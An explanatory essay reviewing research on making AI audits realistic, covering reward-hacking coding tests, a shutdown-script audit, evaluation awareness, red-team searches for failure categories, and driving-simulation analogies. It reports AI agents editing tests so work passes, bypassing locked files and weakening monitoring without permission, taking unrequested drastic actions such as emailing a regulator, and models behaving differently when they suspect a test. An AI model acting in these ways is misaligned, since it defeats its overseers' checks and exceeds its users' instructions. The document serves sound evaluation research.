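The main experiment tested for reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended work. In each of five scenarios, the auditor asked a coding agent to fix a real kind of software bug, such as one in a plotting library. The tests contained a condition that no code fix could satisfy, and the user asked the agent not to change the tests. Changing that condition instead of reporting it as impossible counted as reward hacking.

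Kissane and colleagues ran ten audits of each scenario, using Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor, the tested model and the judge. In one version, the auditor could browse a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, and copy or adapt them. The average win rate against real coding sessions rose from 4.6% with ordinary Petri to 32.8% with this library. The win rate also rose substantially when the auditor was given only the prompts and tool definitions.

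The library suited the scenarios unusually well. For example, it included a real matplotlib bug for the plotting scenario. When the available codebases were less relevant, realism fell slightly, and the auditor more often ignored them and invented its own.

In one scenario, Kissane and colleagues also examined the reasons the judge gave when it correctly identified an audit. With real materials, the judge cited a "too clean" transcript much less often, and unrealistic users or artificial pressure less often. It cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor has more to keep track of in a larger codebase.

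Sonnet 4.5's rate of reward hacking did not change significantly as the audits became more realistic. The rate for Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for frequent reward hacking, rose slightly, with wide error bars. Kissane and colleagues call this a preliminary result that may depend on the model, the task and the degree of realism. A model might change its behaviour only when it is more than 99% sure whether it is in a test.

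The experiment could also have missed a moderate change. If about half of the 50 audits in each condition led to reward hacking, the rates would have to differ by about 20 percentage points to reach statistical significance. The auditor was also instructed to try other wordings if the agent behaved well and to stop once the agent cheated. The measured rate is therefore how often a persistent search finds reward hacking, and such a search may find it whether or not the setting is realistic.

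### Whether awareness causes better behaviour

A more direct way to study the effect of awareness is to alter the model's internal signals associated with being in a test. When earlier researchers did this, models refused fewer harmful requests. This suggests that awareness of being tested is part of why models refuse, but the alteration might also weaken refusal directly.

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, studied QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They identified the 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the model's reasoning. When they held these neurons at their ordinary level, the model almost stopped mentioning tests and refused less often. However, refusals fell even in responses that did not mention a test, and the mentions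 explained only 4–10% of the drop.

Feng and colleagues then repeated the intervention but preserved the part of the neurons' output that pointed in the model's "refusal direction", an internal pattern associated with refusing. This restored about half of the lost refusals, and the model still rarely mentioned tests. About half of the original effect therefore came from interfering with refusal. A reduction in unverbalised awareness of being tested may explain some of the rest, since an internal measure of it also fell, but this depends on the measure being accurate.

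Such internal measures are hard to check against what a model writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open models and found that their internal signals of being in a test only partly matched their written remarks about it. The match varied widely between models and between layers of the same model. A realism constraint that reduces these remarks may therefore leave much of the models' recognition of the test in place.

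### The shutdown audit and real conversations mistaken for tests

Real materials helped much less when the task itself looked like a test. In a second experiment, Kissane and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a series of small programming tasks and administrator access to the computer. The model then received an alert that a script would shut it down and replace it, and that all progress would be lost. It had permission to edit the script, but its instructions were to allow shutdowns.

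| Version of the shutdown audit | Realism win rate |
|---|---|
| Original task, with real materials | near 0% |
| Rewritten task | 15.0% |
| Rewritten task, with real materials | 19.3% |

The rewritten version placed the same threat inside a detailed machine-learning project with several stages. That change had a larger effect than the real materials, which added 4.3 percentage points. These figures come from the mixed set of real transcripts, so they are not directly comparable with the 32.8% for the coding audits.

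Kissane and colleagues then had the judge compare real transcripts with one another. Sonnet 4.5 ranked the coding sessions as most realistic, followed by the conversations with vulnerable users, and then the harmful requests. It tended to pick the harmful conversations as tests, even though every transcript was real. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias.

The judge's label of "test" may be a reasonable guess. Suppose developers run 990 tests in which a model discovers fraud, and the same thing happens in ten real conversations. A judge that labels all 1,000 transcripts as tests will be right 99% of the time, but it will mislabel all ten real conversations. A tester who used this judge as a realism filter would discard audits that closely resembled those ten conversations. The filter rejects events that really happen because they are unusual, much as a naturalness prior steers a driving search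 away from a horse in a city street.

The same suspicion can affect behaviour in deployment. When Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 the opening messages of real harmful conversations, the models remarked that they might be in a test about 1% of the time. A perfectly realistic audit of harmful requests should therefore produce some evaluation awareness too, and driving the rate to zero would make the audit less like deployment in this respect.

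One remedy is to compare each audit with real conversations of the same kind, so that harmfulness alone does not identify the audit as a test. For example, if real harmful requests win only 20% of their comparisons, an audit about a harmful request that also wins 20% is as convincing as the real ones. This requires real harmful conversations, which outside researchers often lack.

### Order effects and weak judges

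Realism win rate also depends on the order of the transcripts. In later tests with ten audits and ten real conversations, Sonnet 4.5 picked the audit as the real one 30 to 43 percentage points more often when the audit came second. For the more capable Claude Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. Sonnet 4.5 showed the same bias on audits built with Kissane and colleagues' library of real materials.

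Showing each pair in both orders removes the advantage of coming second, but position bias still pulls scores towards 50%, which can make a poor imitation look better than it is. A judge that always chose the second transcript would give every audit a win rate of 50%, the same as a perfect imitation. When the same judges rated the transcripts one at a time, no audit scored higher on average than any real conversation. When they compared pairs in both orders, the audits still won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 as judge, and 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5.

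A weak judge can mistake the simulated conversation for the real one more often than not. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran ordinary Petri audits on three models and had each model judge its own audits. Haiku 4.5 made this mistake, with a win rate of 66%, compared with 12% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.7. A win rate therefore depends on both the audit and the judge, so a good score from an old judge is weak evidence of how a newer model would judge the audit.

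Judges may also rely on superficial clues such as formatting. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that models which could detect tests among chat transcripts largely failed when the researchers changed the format. The best AUC was then 0.622, modestly better than guessing. Such a judge could penalise an audit for details that would not affect the tested model's behaviour.

These problems cast more doubt on the exact figure of 32.8% than on the improvement from 4.6%. The same judge produced both figures, and two other measures, verbalised awareness and the ratings of single transcripts, also indicated that real materials made the audits more realistic.

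### Refining each message or continuing a real session

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to improve realism by using more computing time on each of the auditor's messages. In their method, critique refinement, the auditor drafts a message and a copy of the tested model explains what makes it look like a test. The auditor then revises the draft, and the copy picks whichever version looks more like deployment. The strongest setting in their main experiments refined four drafts twice each and then chose the best. The table covers 149 seed instructions, with each tested model acting as its own judge. Its last column shows the change in the overall score for concerning behaviour.

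| Tested model | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, critique refinement | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The refined audits were more realistic and exposed a failure that the ordinary audits had missed. In ordinary audits, the user often announced the harm and Sonnet 4.6 refused. The refined audits were more gradual and placed the harm inside routine work, and Sonnet 4.6 went along with it, often after its own reasoning had identified the problem.

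GPT-5.5's score had come largely from drastic actions that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took them when the scenario combined documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no one else to contact. The refined audits lacked that combination, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the company instead. Greater realism removed some failures and revealed others. Because the scenarios changed too, these shifts do not show how much evaluation awareness had affected the original results.

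Refinement also moved some audits away from their purpose. For GPT-5.5, a score for how closely the audit followed its seed instruction fell from 0.88 to 0.73, mainly because GPT-5.5's critiques seldom accounted for the test's aim. Letting a model help edit its own test could also become risky if a future model were trying to pass, though Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this.

They compared refinement with using a similar amount of computing to run longer audits with many branches, then choosing the most realistic branch. On Sonnet 4.6, that branch reached a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for refinement on the same seed instructions. As with perplexity limits on attack strings, applying the constraint during the search worked better than selecting among finished results. But the many-branched audits found more serious misconduct, so a tester who doubts that current models behave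 differently in tests may prefer them.

Their other method, DISH, runs the tested model inside a coding agent's actual software, so the system prompt and tools are real. On coding scenarios, it raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%, but Opus 4.8's only from 2% to 3%. Even when the audits started from the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions, the best single method's win rate stayed below 20% on both models. These tasks came from real use, so the remaining clues must come mostly from how the auditor simulates the user and environment. AISI had reported near-indistinguishable reruns with earlier models, which suggests that a setting realistic enough for one generation of models may not be realistic enough for the next.

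Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut a real coding session partway through and let an auditor continue it for up to three exchanges, steering the agent towards an opportunity to exceed the user's instructions. On 90 such audits, the win rate was 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the real sessions the audits continued and 0.29 for audits that Petri built from scratch. The comparison set included ten real sessions in which an agent had misbehaved, so misconduct alone was not enough to identify an audit.

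The near-tie arises partly because the judge also read the genuine first part of each transcript. The 90 audits came from only ten real sessions, and the judge was DeepSeek V4 Flash, the same model that wrote the continuations. A stronger judge might detect where the real session ends and the continuation begins. Still, the score for the real sessions is a more useful target than 50%, because it shows how this judge rates genuine sessions of the same kind.

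In all 900 audits, the tested models never stated that they were in a test, and they expressed some doubt in five, compared with one in 100 untouched sessions. The audits still found failures. When a file they needed to edit was locked, the three models bypassed the lock in 87% to 94% of runs. After Lim and Neo added an explicit rule against bypassing the lock, two models stopped entirely, but Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, still bypassed it in 13 of 100 runs.

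Their gentler auditor had the same drawback as Petri 2.0's subtler opportunities. In a scenario about using a colleague's login details, some agents never found the details, so their good behaviour in those runs doesn't show whether they would have used them.

### Realism scores for simulated traffic

Driving researchers also measure how closely a simulation resembles reality, but they usually compare distributions instead of asking a judge. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known example, a public competition from Waymo. Entrants receive 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and must simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, with up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.

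The score measures how probable the recorded future is under the simulated ones. It covers nine quantities, including speed, distance to the nearest object, collisions and leaving the road. For each quantity, the organisers make a histogram of the simulated values. If a quarter of them fall in the same speed range as the recorded car, the recorded speed gets a probability of 0.25. For a quantity measured at $T$ moments, with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, the component score is

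$$m = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)^{1/T}.$$

This is the inverse of perplexity, applied to motion instead of words. The final score is a weighted average of the nine components, in which collisions and road departures count twice as much as the others.

A simulation that moved every road user at constant velocity scored 0.287 in 2023, and the best entry scored 0.645. An exact copy of the recorded future scored only 0.722, because the histograms pool different moments, which spreads the probability over a range of values. The 2025 competition still ranked entries by a score of this kind, according to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025).

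Simulated drivers can get a high realism score without driving well. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compared a model trained on 52 days of human driving with drivers that had learned mainly by practising against copies of themselves. The model trained on human driving had the highest realism score, 0.755, but also a worse collision rate.

Removing collisions can lower the score. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) cites a calculation for hypothetical drivers who otherwise behave exactly like the recorded humans. They score 0.82 if they collide and leave the road as often as the recordings indicate, but 0.72 if they never do. Many of those recorded events are probably labelling errors, so a simulator can score higher by reproducing mistakes in the data.

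Realistic traffic includes some collisions and near misses. Montali and colleagues warn that entrants who minimise collisions may be removing rare events that happen in real traffic, where some drivers are distracted. Some entrants generated many futures and discarded those with collisions. This could also remove collisions that the automated vehicle caused, making its driving look safer than it was.

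A distributional score is better suited to judging a whole simulator than a single failure. An entry that produced 32 varied futures scored 11% higher than one that repeated its most likely future 32 times, though each repeated future might have looked normal. Realism win rate scores each transcript separately, so it can be used to filter individual failures, but it does not measure variety. An auditor could get a high average by producing the same ordinary coding session repeatedly.

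The Waymo score can also miss odd behaviour in part of a scene, because it covers only selected road users. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) therefore adds rates of abnormal events among all moving road users.

Evaluation awareness has no close equivalent in ordinary driving software. A conventional planner computes a path from the positions and speeds it receives, so nothing leads it to drive more carefully in a test. It can still react to artefacts of the simulator. Cars that replay their recorded paths do not respond when the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the original car did, and one may run into it from behind. Montali and colleagues note that replay makes real drivers look far too aggressive, while simple rule-based drivers are too accommodating. A planner tuned among rule-based drivers could learn to force its way into gaps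 that a human driver would not open.

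## Asking whether a similar input would occur in deployment

An input can look like real use and still be one that no user will ever send. Suppose a shop's language model handles refund requests properly, except that it reveals another customer's address when the order number is 73519046. A search over order numbers could find this failure. The request would look ordinary, so a judge computing a realism win rate would have no reason to pick it as the test, and a perplexity filter would let it through. But if the shop gives a million customers random eight-digit order numbers, the chance that one of them gets 73519046 is only about 1%.

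Whether a failure will occur depends on how many inputs the system receives and how many of them would cause it. A judge cannot determine either number by examining a single input, however closely.

### Why neither appearance nor likelihood is enough

*Project* (Roger, 2025), a short note that proposes a method and reports no results, tries to base a realism constraint on whether a similar input would occur in deployment. Roger says that jailbreak searches reveal almost nothing about a model's natural failures. Other testers try to keep their scenarios close to real use, but they have no agreed way to measure this, so people keep arguing about whether an example was cherry-picked, meaning chosen from a great many candidates because the model failed on it.

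Roger's objection to "looking realistic" concerns timestamps. An agent's log may contain dozens of times recorded to the millisecond, and they look harmless whatever their digits. A searcher could choose digits that trigger bad behaviour, much as an attacker can fool an image classifier by changing pixels slightly. Roger would not be shocked if this worked, though he gives no example.

Requiring an input to be likely fails for a related reason. If a log has 50 timestamps and each could end in any of 1,000 millisecond values, the log has $10^{150}$ possible versions, all about equally probable. The doctored version therefore scores about the same as the genuine ones, so a likelihood threshold must accept or reject them all.

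Short prompts have the same problem. Roger showed davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, some requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of short harmful requests. The model gave another request from the collection a probability of around $2^{-30}$, or one in a billion. A request with that probability has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a million requests drawn from the same distribution. We can't tell from a request's probability whether a model that fails on it would also fail on a thousand others or only on that one.

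### A million seeds

Roger proposes that a search should succeed if and only if a similarly bad input would also have turned up in natural use. He deliberately leaves out users who attack the model. To apply the criterion, a tester first trains a simulator, SIM, to imitate the messages of benign users. A seed is a number that fixes the simulator's random choices, so the same seed always produces the same message. If the deployment will receive $n$ inputs, the searcher may choose only from

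$$\{\text{SIM}(1), \text{SIM}(2), \dots, \text{SIM}(n)\}.$$

If a fraction $q$ of all inputs cause the failure, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent inputs does so is

$$1-(1-q)^n \approx 1-e^{-nq}.$$

The chance that at least one of a million inputs causes a given failure is almost 100% if one input in 100,000 causes it, 63% if one in a million does, and 0.1% if one in a billion does. If the simulator is accurate, these figures apply to the searcher's list of inputs as well as to the deployment.

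The constraint limits how much the searcher can choose, regardless of how improbable the result is. Every log on the list can contain 50 improbable timestamps, because nobody picked them. A searcher who wants particular milliseconds in one timestamp has to try about 1,000 seeds. Getting them in two takes about a million seeds, and the other 48 timestamps are still left to chance.

Searching a million seeds one by one is slow, and the result for one seed gives no hint about the next. Roger therefore splits the seed into two numbers from 1 to 1,000, one for each half of the message, which still gives a million messages. The searcher can read the 1,000 openings, pick the ten most promising, and test every continuation of those, which takes 10,000 tests instead of a million. In the general version, the searcher may switch seeds at any point in the text, and each switch uses part of the budget.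 In a conversation, the simulator writes the user's turns and the tested model writes its own.

Splitting the seed has a drawback that the note does not discuss. Each message is still distributed as it would be in deployment, but the million messages share only 1,000 openings. Suppose a failure requires an opening that one user in 100,000 writes, followed by a continuation that one in ten of those users adds. A deployment of a million messages has a 63% chance of at least one such failure. The split list has only about a 1% chance of containing the opening, but if it does, about 100 of the continuations would fail. Both collections average one failure, but a search of the split list will usually find none. Repeating the search with new openings would show how much its result depends on luck.

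Roger suggests a contest to find the least cherry-picked inputs that still cause bad behaviour, and expects people to do much better at it than language models. The failure would have to appear within a set number of tokens, so nobody could win by making the model produce very long outputs. He also suspects that training a model on such inputs would generalise much better than training it on gibberish suffixes, but has not tested this.

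### If the simulator is wrong

The proposal assumes that SIM reproduces the distribution of user messages perfectly. Roger calls this "somewhat unrealistic" but probably fine. The assumption is riskier for a search than for ordinary sampling, because a search for failures will also find the simulator's mistakes if the tested model reacts badly to them. Suppose one simulated message in 1,000 repeats a phrase over and over, which no real user does, and the tested model responds with abuse. The list would contain about 1,000 failures that would never happen in deployment. If the simulator never writes Finnish, the search would miss every failure that only Finnish speakers encounter, much as a search using a traffic prior without jaywalkers would have missed the defect behind the Tempe crash.

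Current simulators are still imperfect. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that its simulator, UserLM-2.0, scored 46.2%, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier one. Real user conversations scored over 30 points higher than UserLM-2.0. The paper also reports that training a simulator to fool a fixed detector can make its conversations easier to distinguish from real ones, because the simulator learns to satisfy a flawed measure of naturalness.

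*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) examined whether simulated users cause the same failures as real ones on $\tau^2$-Bench, which tests customer service agents. With human users, 21% of failures were the user's fault. With simulators built on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT 5.4 Mini, the share ranged from 29% to 94%, depending on the method. After excluding failures caused by the user or the test environment, agents succeeded about 75% of the time with one of these simulators, almost exactly the same rate as with humans. But 59% to 65% of the failures with that simulator were the simulated user's fault, which a tester who looked only at the adjusted success rate would miss.

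Users of a narrow product may be easier to simulate. *DIAL* (2025) trained simulated users for mental health support and reports that they reliably predicted how models performed with real users. But predicting overall performance requires much less accuracy than reproducing failures that one user in a million would trigger.

### Searching for categories of query

If nobody can simulate individual users precisely enough, a tester can search for categories of messages instead of individual ones. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of query in which a model often breaks a stated rule. A category is a short list of attributes in ordinary language, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." Many different messages fit a category, so a failure that recurs across them does not depend on one exact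 wording.

They collected 1.4 million opening messages from public datasets, about half of them from WildChat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described each message with ten attributes. From these they trained one model to generate plausible categories and another to write queries that fit a given category. The tested model answers $k = 16$ queries $x_1, \dots, x_k$ from the category $c$, and a scoring model rates how badly each answer $y_i$ breaks the rule. The category's score is the average,

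$$R(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x_i, y_i).$$

One search method, category-level reinforcement learning (CRL), rewards the category generator for high-scoring categories and leaves the query writer unchanged, so the queries stay varied and fairly natural. Another, query-category iteration (QCI), keeps the five worst query-answer pairs found so far, asks a language model what the queries have in common, and then tests new queries that share some of those attributes.

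The rules were 12 principles from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, such as not being sexist and not encouraging illegal behaviour. The table gives the score of the best category for illegal behaviour, after 102,400 queries to each tested model.

| Tested model | Random categories | CRL | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| Gemma3-12B | −2.26 | 2.15 | 0.41 |
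| Qwen3-30B | −2.73 | 1.86 | 1.27 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |

The scoring model learned from pairs of answers, so only differences between these scores have meaning. If one answer to Llama's queries scores 3.21 and another scores −2.25, a judge should call the first one worse about 99.6% of the time. Both methods clearly beat random sampling, but the scores are not the share of answers that broke the rule, so the table does not show how often a user in the category would receive a harmful answer.

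The highest-scoring categories are also somewhat less bad than their scores suggest. The budget covers 6,400 categories at 16 queries each, and the highest of so many noisy averages is probably partly due to luck. Selecting and scoring a category on the same queries is circular, but a tester can correct for this by scoring the winning category again on new queries. AISI's Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues explicitly guarded against this kind of circular analysis in *Propensity Inference*, where they measured how 12 features of an environment affect a model's behaviour.

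### Prison tools, Paris and the Spring Festival

Rahn and colleagues found that unrestricted searches often produced categories resembling jailbreaks. CRL's best category for eliciting abuse from GPT-4.1-Mini had more than ten attributes, including instructions to be rude and confrontational, profanity in Spanish, and a closing "Comenzamos!", which made it close to a single prompt. The scores in the table also come from unrestricted searches, so some of the advantage over random sampling may come from queries that ask for misconduct.

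To find failures on innocent queries, they added a filter that gives the lowest possible score to any query that asks for bad behaviour too explicitly. The filtered searches, which covered seven models in all, found these categories among others:

- GPT-4.1-Mini, asked for a list of prison survival tools, recommended improvised blades and lockpicks.
- Claude Opus 4.1, asked for ten business ideas in the "grey market" for cars, suggested odometer fraud and staged accidents.
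- Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked in Russian for the disadvantages of Paris for tourists, warned of "aggressive migrants".
- Llama-3.1-8B, asked in Chinese for a timeline of future technology, predicted that AI would rule humanity.

Some of the other failures are debatable. When users asked in Chinese for a casual essay about the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote fondly about childhood, which broke the rule against claiming a life history. But a user who asks for such an essay may well expect a first-person narrator. Llama wrote sexist and racist advertisements when asked to represent the social attitudes of the 1950s authentically. That request is leading, even though it doesn't ask for prejudice outright.

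A longer list of attributes in a category makes the failure more reliable but reduces the number of users who will ever write a matching query. When Rahn and colleagues altered any one of the four attributes in the Paris category, Haiku portrayed migrants as a problem less often. Removing attributes from the Spring Festival category likewise made Sonnet 4 mention a family less often.

If a deployment receives $N$ queries, a share $s$ of them fall in the category, and the model fails on a share $v$ of those, the expected number of failures is $N s v$. Suppose one query in 1,000 asks for business ideas, one in 1,000 of those concerns grey-market cars, one in ten of those asks for exactly ten items, and one in five of those wants a minimal style. The category then receives one query in 50 million. At a failure rate of 50%, the model would produce about ten failures in a billion queries and probably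 none in a million.

Rahn and colleagues argue that their categories are general enough to appear in real deployments. This is plausible for a question about Paris, but their experiments measure how models behave within a category, not how many users write such queries. Their training data give only a rough idea of how common these queries are, because they contain first messages to public chatbots, with duplicates and much of the repetitive spam removed. A developer with access to its own traffic could count the matching queries.

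### The propensity bound

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, searches for individual prompts by training language models to write them instead of optimising strings of tokens. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version that favoured prompts scored as fluent by another language model, which constrains only how the prompts read.

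Rare behaviours are hard to search for in this way because the prompt writer gets almost no feedback. If a prompt triggers the behaviour once in 10,000 replies, a few hundred samples will usually miss it, and the prompt will look no better than a useless one. Transluce's 2025 solution, the propensity bound, samples replies from a second model that shows the behaviour more readily, then corrects for the difference between the two models. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) reuses the method and describes the reward as a score for the reply plus a correction for how likely the tested model was to give it.

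Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the tested model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $q(y \mid x)$ the same probability for the second model, and $S(x,y)$ the score. A bound of this kind follows from Jensen's inequality:

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[e^{S(x,y)}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[S(x,y) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)\right].$$

If $S$ is zero when the reply shows the behaviour and very negative otherwise, the left side is roughly the logarithm of how often the tested model shows it. At a rate of one in 10,000, the right side is at most about −9.2. If a better prompt raises the rate to one in 1,000, this limit rises to about −6.9. The prompt writer can therefore learn from the improvement long before the behaviour appears in an ordinary sample.

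The bound concerns how often a model misbehaves once it has received the prompt, which corresponds to $v$ in the calculation for categories. It does not estimate $s$, the share of users who would send something similar. Transluce's summary on *3b1b Talent*, 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, says that the trained agents write "realistic natural-language prompts" and found models that encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming ones. A prompt can be in natural language and seem ordinary even if few users would send anything like it.

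In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, Schwettmann (2025) says that Transluce's methods identify which situations elicit a behaviour but do not establish how likely those situations are in the real world. She suggests measuring the behaviour on real user data where available, and otherwise building realistic user simulators. Building simulators brings back the difficulty with SIM.

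### WeirdChat

In July 2026, Transluce published *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of such failures. It contains over 1,300 patterns of behaviour and 175,000 transcripts from six open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B. Every failure follows a single user message. The researchers found these messages both by using the model's internals to evolve prompts towards a behaviour and by generating and testing prompts in large numbers without access to the internals.

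DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. Another model, Inkling, made a sexual advance to someone who had asked about cleaning grout. Most seriously, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B told a user with high medical bills to end his life to relieve his family.

Chowdhury and colleagues put much of their effort into the judge. An early version counted advice to apply ice to the skin as encouragement of self-harm. People reviewed transcripts that the search had found, and a language model revised the judge's criteria until the judge's labels consistently matched the reviewers'. The reviewers checked whether each reply showed the behaviour, not whether anyone would have sent the message.

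For each pattern, they grouped similar prompts and sampled many new replies to estimate how often the behaviour occurs. The rates range from 1% to nearly 100%. Sampling new replies guards against cherry-picking a lucky one, but the prompts may still be cherry-picked because they come from the search. In the grout example, the user mentions being "on my hands and knees", exhausted, "a total mess" and "getting so dirty". Somebody might write that, but a search for sexual replies would also favour such double meanings. A tester could take ordinary questions about dirty floors from real conversations and measure how often Inkling responds the same way.

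For common failures, a tester can examine real use instead of searching. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of 4,990 coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection. The rate was 0.0% among 3,671 of Transluce's own transcripts, which suggests that the frequency of a failure can vary widely between deployments. Even if none of the 3,671 sessions contained a case, the true rate could still be close to one in 1,200, so direct measurement can miss failures that a large service would produce every day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to estimate how often such rare failures occur by extrapolating from smaller samples, and cites work on automated driving as a precedent.

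### Classes of driving scenes

The chance that an exact input will recur is even less informative in driving than in text, because positions and speeds vary continuously. A cut-in trajectory taken from a recording is as unlikely to recur exactly as one engineered by a search. It is more useful to ask whether the ego vehicle also crashes in similar scenes.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s when a car cuts in 11.4 metres ahead at 20 m/s, and the ego vehicle hits it. An engineer could repeat the scene with gaps from 5 to 20 metres and small changes to the other car's path. If the crash happens only at 11.4 metres on the original path, it probably depended on a coincidence that will seldom recur. If it happens at every gap from 8 to 14 metres on most paths, any driver who cuts in at that speed and within that range could cause it. A car that reacts after one second and brakes at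 6 m/s² needs only about 7.1 metres to avoid contact, so the planner should have avoided the crash at every gap in that range.

The cut-in requirement in UN Regulation No. 157 already applies to a class of scenes, so nobody has to show that a particular trajectory is likely. At this closing speed, it covers every gap above about 3.8 metres, subject to its visibility condition.

A class can also be cherry-picked. "Cut-ins with a gap of 11.3 to 11.5 metres, by a car that brakes 0.4 seconds after crossing the line" is barely broader than a single trajectory, like CRL's category with more than ten attributes. An engineer can reduce this risk by defining the class before the search, or by testing it afterwards on scenes the search did not use. The paths within the class should also come from recorded cut-ins where possible, since a grid of gaps and speeds may include combinations that drivers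 never produce.

Very broad classes cause the opposite problem. If the planner crashes in 5% of cut-ins between 5 and 50 metres, the crashes might be scattered across that range or concentrated between 8 and 10 metres, where the planner might fail nearly every time. Reporting the failure rate for each smaller range of gaps would distinguish the two cases. Testers could then check recordings to see whether drivers cut in at the gaps where the planner fails.

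## When an unrealistic failure is still evidence

A system's failure can be evidence about the system even if the input that caused it will never occur again. The strength of that evidence depends on the claim it is used to support. In its instructions for a language model that judges audits, *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) states that an unrealistic scenario does not necessarily invalidate worrying behaviour, but makes it harder to assess what the audited model would do in deployment. The table separates four claims that people easily confuse.

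| Claim | What one unrealistic failure contributes |
|---|---|
| The system never fails in this way | Refutes the claim, if the claim covers that input |
| The system has a particular defect | Supports the claim, if the defect caused the failure |
| An attacker can exploit the defect | Supports the claim, if an attacker could supply the input |
| The system will fail often in use | Very little, unless we know how common such inputs are |

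Suppose a bank says that its language model never reveals one customer's balance to another. A single reply that does so refutes the claim, even if the request was gibberish. The same kind of evidence may not refute a narrower claim. If a pedestrian walks into a stopped car, the collision refutes the claim that the car is never in a collision, but not the claim that it never causes one. Hubinger's defence of the blackmail study also concerns a claim about all cases: that training against blackmail works even in strange situations.

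A claim about how often a model fails needs different evidence. If a search makes a model fail on 80% of the prompts it tries, that rate depends on how well the search chose its prompts, and customers choose theirs differently. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites work by Chouldechova and colleagues, who concluded that attack success rates also rarely meet the conditions for a valid comparison between systems.

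Most disputes concern the two claims in the middle of the table. To get from a single failure to a conclusion about safety, a tester needs three premises:

1. The system failed on input $x$.
2. A defect in the system caused the failure, and not the simulator, the judge or an impossible task.
3. The same defect acts on inputs that will occur in use, or that an attacker can supply.
4. Therefore, the failure bears on safety in use.

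This argument does not require $x$ itself to be realistic. If a car hits a horse in a city street because its planner brakes only for objects on a fixed list, it will also hit a wardrobe that has fallen off a van. The horse may never appear again, but the defect will matter whenever an unlisted object is in the road.

### Whether the system really failed

The strongest reason to doubt that a system failed on a particular input is that a large search will turn up flukes. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply about once in every 1,000 replies, whatever the prompt. A search that tries 10,000 prompts once each will report about ten failures, even though those ten prompts are no more likely to cause harmful replies than the rest. If the tester sends each of the ten another 20 times, the 200 new replies will probably contain no failures. A prompt that fails in ten of its 20 repeats clearly has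 a failure rate higher than one in 1,000.

The flukes still suggest that the model fails once in 1,000 replies, whatever the prompt. For a product with many users, that is probably worse than a weakness to one odd prompt.

The tested version may also differ from the version people use, because developers often test a model without the product's instructions, filters and monitoring. Such a failure is evidence about the model, but the product may block the input or stop the harmful action. The tester should therefore also try the input on the complete product, and have a person read the results in case the judge was wrong.

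### What caused the failure

A search exploits the weakest part of a test, which is often the scoring. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's work on automated attackers. A model had instructions never to output emojis, symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked it, in Chinese, to reply in Chinese, and the automatic grader recorded a violation. The paper reports that its attackers commonly use ambiguous cases like this one. The model arguably did nothing wrong, and a developer who trained it on this "failure" might teach it to avoid Chinese.

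The cause of a failure can also be hard to identify in driving tests. Corso and colleagues blamed the car for the crash that sensor noise had caused, but their search chose every noise value between 0 and 1, so the errors in a measured position could never be negative. Real sensor errors probably vary in both directions, and software that combines several readings would cancel many of them. An engineer could replay the scene with errors recorded from a real sensor. If the car still failed to stop, blaming the car would no longer depend on the one-sided noise.

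With a language model, the suspected cause of a failure is often a cue in the prompt. The tester can remove only that cue and run the prompt again, as nostalgebraist did with one instruction in the rewritten blackmail scenario. Adding the cue to an ordinary prompt also helps, because removing it changes nothing if another cue is enough to cause the failure.

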